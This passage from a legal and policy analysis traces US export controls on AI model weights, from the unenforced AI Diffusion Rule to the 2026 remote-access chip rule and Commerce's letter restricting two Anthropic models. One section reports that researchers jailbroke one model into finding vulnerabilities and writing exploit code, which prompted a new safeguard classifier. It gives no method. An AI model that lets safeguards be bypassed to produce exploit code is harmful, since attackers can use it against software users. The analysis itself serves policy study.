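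On the same day BIS issued three guidance documents, including a policy statement on training AI models that shows how the new administration preferred to deal with dangerous models. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a company may need a licence to supply advanced chips to someone who will train models for a party headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, if the company knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same applies to Americans who support such training in other ways. This requirement depends on the model's purpose, whereas ECCN 4E091 covered large models whatever their purpose. A model trained with 10^24 operations for a Chinese intelligence service can therefore trigger the requirement, while a Chinese retailer's model trained with 10^27 can't.

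### What companies and allies had objected to

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) docket for the rule shows 67 public comments. Some commenters wanted weights protected. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, for instance, asked BIS to secure key models stored abroad. But the loudest complaints, which companies and governments made in public, were overwhelmingly about chips and the ranking of countries.

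In January 2025, Nvidia, which sells chips, publicly attacked the rule for restricting hardware, including technology found in ordinary gaming computers. Oracle, which rents out computing power worldwide, warned that the rule would shrink the market for American chip and cloud companies and hand it to Chinese competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, objected to the numerical limits on chips for second-tier countries but accepted that data centres should meet security standards. BIS had taken its storage conditions for model weights from those standards, so Microsoft's position was compatible with keeping the conditions.

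The two model developers that took the most detailed positions wanted to keep the rule but change it. OpenAI suggested in March 2025 that the government keep a system of country tiers but open the top tier to more countries. Anthropic supported the rule and in April asked for a lower limit on the chips a customer in a second-tier country could buy without a licence, more money for enforcement, and a way for trustworthy countries to obtain more chips by agreement with the United States. Both companies owned model weights that the rule might soon control, but their main proposals concerned who could buy chips.

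Allied governments complained about their own access to chips. When BIS released the rule, two European commissioners said they were concerned about its restrictions on AI chips for some EU member states. After the May announcement, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said EU countries should be able to buy advanced chips without limitations. According to ABC News, he called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk".

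Developers had little reason to fight the control on weights because it would have cost them almost nothing at first, so this silence on weights should not be read as approval. A chip company, by contrast, could count the sales at risk in its order book. At most, one can say that the control on weights had few declared opponents and no powerful group with a reason to save it. The administration withdrew the whole rule, including the control on weights, to please critics of the chip limits.

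### In the regulations but not enforced

The licence requirement for weights stayed in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for 553 days after its compliance date, and more models came under it during that time. Epoch AI's estimates put Grok 3 and Grok 4 well over the threshold, so the requirement probably covered at least two models by the summer of 2025, although nobody applied it.

For chips, the instruction not to enforce the 2025 rule made it hard for exporters to tell which requirements applied. The rule had replaced the older licence requirements, which covered certain groups of countries, with a worldwide one. The published regulations therefore contained a requirement that BIS was not enforcing and omitted the older ones that it expected exporters to follow. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that its informal rescission had left the earlier regulations in place, including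 the requirement for chips going to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, as Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports. Some parts of the 2025 rule also restated older guidance, and it was unclear whether those parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

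BIS had never controlled model weights before 2025, so if 4E091 did not apply, no other control specific to weights did.

Unpublished weights from the United States were still subject to the EAR. An exporter who ignored 4E091 had to treat them like any other technology not named on the control list. Most such technology can go to most countries without a licence, but part 744 still applies. For example, a US company would have needed a licence to give its weights to Huawei, because BIS requires one for everything subject to the EAR that goes to Huawei.

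### What a cautious lawyer would have advised

Suppose that in August 2025 a US developer has a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to send copies of the weights abroad. Its lawyer has the regulations on one side of the desk and the press release on the other. Following the text costs very little in some cases and a great deal in others:

| Planned transfer | What the text required | Sensible advice |
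|---|---|---|
| To the developer's own data centre in Britain | No licence if the transfer met the conditions of License Exception AIA | Meet the conditions and keep records |
| To a start-up in Warsaw | A licence, with a presumption of denial | Offer an API, or ask BIS for a written answer before sending anything |
| To a company in Shanghai | A licence, with a presumption of denial | Don't send the weights |

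The lawyer in the British case doesn't have to decide whether the rule is still in effect. The developer would need the exception only if BIS enforced the licence requirement, and in that case the exception would apply too. The developer only has to tell the data centre which ECCN applies, keep its records, and plan to meet the storage conditions by January 2026.

The Warsaw start-up is the hard case because only the press release makes the transfer look safe. Kessler had said what his officials would do, but not that unlicensed exports were lawful or that nobody would ever punish exports made in the meantime. He had instructed enforcement officials at BIS, but the Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases. He or a successor could also withdraw the instruction at any time. A commercially minded lawyer might still have allowed the transfer, reasoning that no official was likely to punish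 a company for relying on the government's statement, but a cautious lawyer would have wanted that assurance in a letter.

Apple and Google had faced the same legal problem a few months earlier, when a public promise of non-enforcement left a prohibition in place. From 19 January 2025, a federal statute prohibited them from distributing the TikTok app in the United States. President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, but the companies didn't return the app to their stores until mid-February, after the department had assured them in writing that they wouldn't be liable. They had more at stake than an exporter of weights, because the statute set penalties of up to $5,000 for each user.

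The lawyer would barely need to consider 4E091 for the company in Shanghai. The 13 May policy statement already warned against helping to train models for Chinese military intelligence, and the developer could hardly be sure where a copy would end up. The government also had other ways to stop a transfer, as Anthropic found when it received a letter in June 2026.

### Whether later officials could have brought a case

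The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty or bring criminal charges for a breach of the export rules. In April 2024, Congress doubled this period for breaches of economic sanctions but left it unchanged for export controls. The government could therefore have brought a case over a transfer to Warsaw on 1 August 2025 until the end of July 2030. The next president takes office on 20 January 2029, so new officials who disagreed with Kessler would have had about eighteen months to act. For a transfer in the last days before the formal removal, they would have had until November 2031.

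The removal didn't by itself end liability for earlier breaches. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court let the government prosecute people who had sold beef above a wartime price ceiling, although officials had revoked the regulation before prosecutors brought charges. The Court reasoned that the statute behind the regulation was still in force. The Export Control Reform Act, which made breaking the export regulations an offence, is also still in force.

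A company would have had a good defence, though. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), a company had discharged waste into a river without a permit when the responsible agency's regulations suggested it didn't need one. The Supreme Court held that the company must be allowed to show that the agency had misled it. An exporter of weights could similarly point to Kessler's statement. The comparison is imperfect because the agency in the river case had told companies what the law meant, whereas BIS had only told them what its officials would do. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors would also have to prove that the company broke the rules wilfully, which is difficult if it relied on a public announcement by the agency in charge.

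The formal removal strengthened this defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the changes "formalize" a rescission announced in May 2025. That wording fits the view that the rule ended in practice in 2025 better than it fits an attempt to punish somebody for breaking it in 2026. A case over weights alone was always unlikely, but the lawyer couldn't honestly have told the client that it was impossible.

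The same document gives a reason for such caution. Since October 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. Many companies understood this to cover chips that a Chinese company would receive, but not chips that it only rented in a country such as Malaysia. In November 2026, BIS stated that the requirement had always been broader. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now says that it applies when the Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it tells companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

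The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, treats this as a retroactive ban. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025), an earlier article from the same blog, explains why companies might feel misled. In October 2023, BIS had written that it was concerned about rented computing and was still considering how to respond, which reads like an admission that its rules didn't yet cover it. Morrison Foerster call the new claims "contestable". BIS had never promised not to enforce the 2023 requirement, so exporters of weights were in a better position than the owners of these data centres. But the episode shows that officials sometimes reread old rules and interpret them more broadly than companies did.

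### The long wait for a replacement

BIS listed the rescission in its regulatory agenda in 2025, under the title "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". That July, the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for exporting America's "full AI technology stack", including models, to every country willing to join an American alliance. A worldwide licence requirement for weights fits badly with this aim, although companies can also sell a model abroad without sending the weights. According to Miller Chevalier, BIS's regulatory plan for 2026 was both to carry out the export-control parts of the Action Plan and to formally rescind the old rule by the end of the fiscal year in September. BIS rescinded the rule seven weeks after that date.

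In the meantime, a gap had opened in the rules on rented computing. Mondaq's May 2025 article describes the old rule's warning to cloud providers about models covered by 4E091 as an indirect restriction on cloud services for Chinese AI developers, and observes that the rescission would reopen this loophole. So the control on weights, which was meant to keep finished models away from rivals, had also given BIS some hold over rivals who trained their own models on rented American chips.

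Chinese companies had a strong incentive to rent the most advanced chips because they couldn't lawfully buy them. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become leading importers of these chips, and the National Law Review's commentary attributes much of this demand to Chinese customers. The replacement rule that BIS eventually wrote targeted this trade.

### What the November 2026 rule removed

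BIS announced the new interim final rule on 15 November 2026 and published it four days later. According to the announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

Holland & Knight list the provisions that BIS took out of the regulations. Four of them had governed weights:

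| Provision removed | What it had done | Position from 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 | Required a licence to send controlled weights anywhere in the world | Unpublished US weights need a licence only if another rule, such as one in part 744, calls for it |
| Section 734.9(l) | Extended US jurisdiction to weights trained abroad on certain chips | Such weights are outside the EAR unless another foreign direct product rule covers them |
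| License Exception AIA | Let companies from listed countries receive weights if their storage was secure | Companies no longer need the exception, so its storage conditions have no purpose |
| Data-centre validated end user authorisation | Limited where approved companies could train and store controlled models | Those limits are gone |

Removing 734.9(l) changed the law more than removing 4E091 did. BIS still has jurisdiction over weights that start out in the United States, so it can restrict them again by adding an entry to the control list or writing to a company. But the laboratory in Lyon that trained its own model on American-designed chips can now give its weights to the university in Morocco without US permission, and BIS would have to write a new jurisdictional rule before it could restrict that transfer.

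Removing the data-centre authorisation went beyond undoing the 2025 rule, because BIS had created that programme in October 2024. BIS gave up its claim to foreign weights but kept some of what it had added in 2025, including jurisdiction over the foreign-made chips used to produce such weights. Morrison Foerster points out that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies to chips going anywhere in the world. A chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to Paris therefore remains under US jurisdiction, even though the worldwide licence requirement has gone.

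In the summary and the opening of the background section of the 2026 rule, BIS gives no separate reason for dropping the control on weights. It refers to the May 2025 announcement and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule was never enforced. When listing what the new rule does, BIS names the worldwide licence requirement for chips and then adds "other regulatory changes", which must include the removal of the control on weights.

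BIS was still worried about advanced models, but it changed what companies needed a licence for. In the background section, it warns, much as it did in the 2025 preamble, that these models could help develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. It also mentions "algorithmic theft".

### From weights back to chips

The new section 744.24 requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will give companies from arms-embargoed countries remote access to computing power above a set limit. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 units each. A data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence if it starts renting out more than this to such companies.

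This limit is far below the scale of the old threshold for weights. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. In 90 days they would perform about 2.4 × 10^24, somewhat less than DeepSeek used for V3. Under the 2025 rule, BIS would not have controlled the weights of a model that small. Under the 2026 rule, a data centre in Malaysia generally needs a licence to rent more than 760 chips to a Chinese company, however small the models the company plans to train. BIS makes an exception if the chips are used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, but it requires a report on such arrangements.

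Models still play a part in the new control, but only as a reason to restrict chips. Holland & Knight quote a passage in which BIS extends the requirement to data centres whose customers aren't from an arms-embargoed country but are training models for a company that is, or "providing SI models" to one. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.) If a start-up in Singapore trains a model on rented chips and gives the weights to a company in Shanghai, the data centre may need a licence for the chips, but the start-up doesn't need one to send the weights unless another rule applies. BIS has in effect asked chip owners to find out what their customers do with the weights, as it had asked cloud providers to do in red flag 28.

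The government may have replaced a control that had a clear legal basis with one that has a weaker basis. Sending weights abroad is plainly an export, but for years BIS had told cloud providers that renting out computing power isn't. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress hasn't passed. BIS avoids this problem by treating a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a transfer of the chips. A data-centre owner could argue that this interprets "transfer" too broadly.

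The new control also does little to stop someone from running a model they have already copied. Forty H100s, enough to run a model the size of Kimi K3, come to about five per cent of the limit. A Chinese company that obtained the weights of an American frontier model could rent that many chips in Malaysia without triggering section 744.24.

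## Controlling access by letter: the 2026 order to Anthropic

While BIS kept ECCN 4E091 in the regulations without enforcing it, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two closed AI models by sending a letter to one company, Anthropic. The letter concerned who could use the models, and the location of the weights hardly mattered.

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026 as versions of the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyber attacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Three days after the release, Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

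### What happened in June 2026

The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way to *jailbreak* Fable, or get round its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Officials and the company disagree about what came next. An administration official says in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the government tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a similar account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. But a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable with Anthropic before the release and approved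 it, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required an individual licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic says the order took effect immediately.

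Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A provider can guess a user's location from an internet address, but a Canadian engineer in Seattle is a foreign person under the EAR, and her address looks like her American colleague's. Verifying nationality is even harder when people use the model through a business customer. If a bank in Chicago builds Fable into the software that answers its customers' questions, Anthropic sees only requests from the bank's server, and the bank may not know which customers are foreigners. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an alert by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the same difficulty with internal tools and autonomous agents that pass requests to a controlled model.

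So the company disabled both models for all users within hours but kept its older models available. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials the following Monday. Cybersecurity professionals also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Reuters reported more than 80 signatories, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported more than 120.

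Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, two weeks after the first letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos to organisations named in an annex, or to foreign employees of those organisations or of Anthropic itself. Fable stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable came back the next day. Mythos returned only for a set of approved US organisations, and Anthropic kept coordinating with the government over who else could have it, although it no longer needed a licence.

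Before restoring Fable, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

It's hard to tell how much danger the order averted. Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, anyone who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 could get the same help while Fable was switched off. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had good reason to want its product back. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling a cyber weapon. *Did the US Government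 Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a further report, from a single source, that officials worried about a China-linked group with access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it.

### The is-informed letter

Lutnick's order was an *is-informed letter*, in which BIS tells one company that named transactions need a licence. BIS doesn't have to publish a rule or wait for comments, and it doesn't make the letters public. Under much of part 744, exporters must judge whether a customer or a use is suspicious enough to require a licence, but a company that has received a letter can't claim afterwards that it didn't know it needed one. WilmerHale notes that BIS gave itself a further power to send such letters about specified items in its November 2026 rule.

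BIS had mostly used such letters for chips and chipmaking equipment. In August 2022 it wrote to Nvidia about exports of its leading data-centre chips to China, and six weeks later it published the first general chip controls. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that letters often come before broader public restrictions. In April 2025 another letter stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and according to The National Law Review, the only public record of the letter was the company's securities filing. BIS reversed its position that July without publishing anything.

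The Nvidia letters concerned hardware shipped to particular countries. The letter to Anthropic covered every country and every foreigner in the United States, and it concerned a product that customers use without receiving a copy.

A letter also binds only the company that receives it. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although by Anthropic's account it could find the same vulnerabilities. Some observers suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out. Earlier that year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. Officials attributed the order to Anthropic's refusal to act on their warning. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the letter contained no general standard for comparing the two companies' models. Officials can't easily use a threshold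 of 10^26 operations to target one company, although it is a crude measure of danger.

The government also limited access to a model by request, without a letter. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI did so on 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, and that order gave it good reason to take the request seriously.

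### The legal grounds, and the entry Lutnick didn't use

Lutnick cited two provisions. One, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The statute lists a notice to one person as an example of an interim control, which helps the government. But the provision applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which is supposed to include a public comment period.

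On 18 June, four members of the House sent Lutnick a letter asking whether he had followed such a process (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia. Writing on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give a factual basis for finding such a risk, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The worldwide scope helps guard against an accomplice in Toronto typing questions for an office in Beijing, but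 the letter didn't require a licence for an American accomplice doing the same in Texas.

Published accounts of the letter don't mention 4E091. The House members asked about several provisions by number, but not 4E091. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, a reposted news item that goes through the letter's definitions of export, reexport and transfer, doesn't list any ECCN. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the letter, discusses classification under an ECCN as an alternative Commerce might have used. It considers this unlikely because BIS had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, but 4E091 was still in the regulations in June 2026.

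Invoking 4E091 would have embarrassed an administration that had promised not to enforce it, and would have achieved little. The entry controls weights, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that the weights of models like Anthropic's stay in the United States while people everywhere use them through cloud services. The 2025 rule also exempted permanent employees of US companies, so most of Anthropic's foreign researchers could have kept working. Lutnick therefore had to treat access itself as an export to stop foreign customers from using Fable.

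### Whether access is an export

In the passages that newspapers quoted, the first letter requires a licence for exporting, transferring and releasing the models. Anthropic took this to mean all access by foreigners, and the second letter supports this reading. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick as having found the safeguards sufficient for trusted partners "to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model". For that reason, he said, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export it to them.

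Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling: the weights, the model's outputs, and access to the running model. Weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

There is also a plausible argument for controlling some outputs. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item. If Fable told someone in Minsk how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer might be controlled technology, wherever the weights were. But the letter also covered everyday answers, such as help with a tax form, and according to Mayer Brown it didn't identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

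The remaining question is whether access itself is an export. For people inside the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't one because it doesn't reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review applies this to Fable, whose users never see the weights, the architecture or the source code. For users abroad, Mayer Brown points to BIS's guidance that cloud computing is a service, not an export. BIS's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 were all still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

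Lutnick could reply that distillation, which Anthropic itself had complained about, makes the old distinction unsafe. Harvard Law Review answers with the example of object code. Skilled people can turn it back into source code with much work, but the EAR still exclude it from deemed exports. Distillation also requires a large number of answers, and the campaigns Anthropic had reported involved millions of exchanges. That would justify controls on suspicious accounts or very heavy use, but hardly on a pharmacist in Lisbon who asks ten questions a day.

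Harvard Law Review makes one of the weaker arguments against the letter, suggesting that Anthropic might have relied on the exemption for published software because it had made Fable so widely available. But if customers never receive the model, as the main argument against the letter holds, Anthropic can't have published it by letting them send it questions.

Critics also asked why BIS would need the Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January 2026, if BIS already had power over remote access. Their argument isn't conclusive, since legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has, but it is awkward for BIS, which had argued for the bill.

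Sanctions law is another possible basis for the order. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury has already used it to stop the supply of certain cloud services to Russia. But according to Harvard Law Review, the Act probably would not have supported the order any better, because Congress has barred its use to control "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

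On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, partly because it went beyond Commerce's authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a court to set aside. By then the order, based on his reading of the law, had kept two products off the market for more than two weeks without a judge's approval. A company facing criminal penalties can't safely keep a service running while its lawyers dispute the meaning of "release", and Anthropic complied immediately, although it had called the order a misunderstanding.

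### The letter and the rule compared

| | Letter of 12 June 2026 | AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Item controlled | Two named models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations |
| Trigger | Officials' judgement that military intelligence services might get the models | The number of training operations |
| Act controlled | Export, transfer or release, which Commerce took to include access | Sending weights abroad or passing them to a new user or use; no new limit on queries |
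| Notice given | None | 120 days for the licence requirement, a year for the storage conditions |
| Exceptions | None at first; listed organisations from 26 June, for Mythos only | License Exception AIA for companies from listed countries |
| Foreign staff | Licence needed, even for Anthropic's own employees | No licence for permanent employees of companies from listed countries |
| Effect | Both models off worldwide within hours; controls lifted after 18 days | Never enforced |

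Commerce could easily check whether Anthropic had obeyed by having an official at an embassy in Tokyo try to log in. That test would not have revealed a copy of the weights sent to Tokyo in breach of the 2025 rule. The letter also worked quickly because the weights were on servers that Anthropic could control, so the company could cut off every user at once.

Much of this certainty, however, came from shutting the models down completely. If Anthropic had been given a month to check every user's passport, an intelligence service could still have forged one or set up a company in Delaware. Anthropic had already accused Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts. A selective control depends on customers telling the truth, much as cloud providers had to rely on customers' answers under red flag 28. Anthropic could be sure of excluding spies only by switching the models off for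 everyone, including the bank in Chicago.

The order also harmed lawful users. Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Some of them had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did, so an order meant to keep the tool from attackers also took it from defenders. At the G7 summit that month, according to The National Law Review, President Macron of France warned that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight. The 2025 rule would not have restricted foreign customers' access to models.

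The two approaches also differ in how a company learns what would free it from the controls. An exporter could read the conditions of License Exception AIA in the Federal Register and decide whether to meet them. Anthropic had to find out in almost daily meetings what would satisfy the government. When the controls ended, it announced that it would give officials expanded early access to its most advanced models, share information about jailbreaks with them and set aside computing power for their research. An August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) describes this settlement as negotiated "outside of public view". As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria for dangerous models under 0Y521, a holding category for items that aren't yet on the control list. Every developer would then know the standard, and BIS could still act quickly.

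An access control can't stop someone from running weights they have already stolen. If a thief had copied the weights of Mythos on 11 June, he could have run them for the rest of the month while Anthropic's own customers waited for access. The letter was useful only as long as the weights were secure, and Commerce was not enforcing any rule to keep them secure. But securing the weights wouldn't have prevented the jailbreak, because the Amazon researchers needed only access to the model.

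Neither approach works on weights that anyone can download. On 16 July, two weeks after Fable returned, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. According to The National Law Review, K3 soon ranked ahead of Fable 5 on a leading test of programming. It was weaker at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government assessment in which K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 tasks, while the best closed models, tested without their safeguards, averaged 20. So in the summer of 2026, a government could still withhold some hacking ability from foreign hackers by switching off a closed model, but a customer who had used Fable for programming could soon download a substitute from China.
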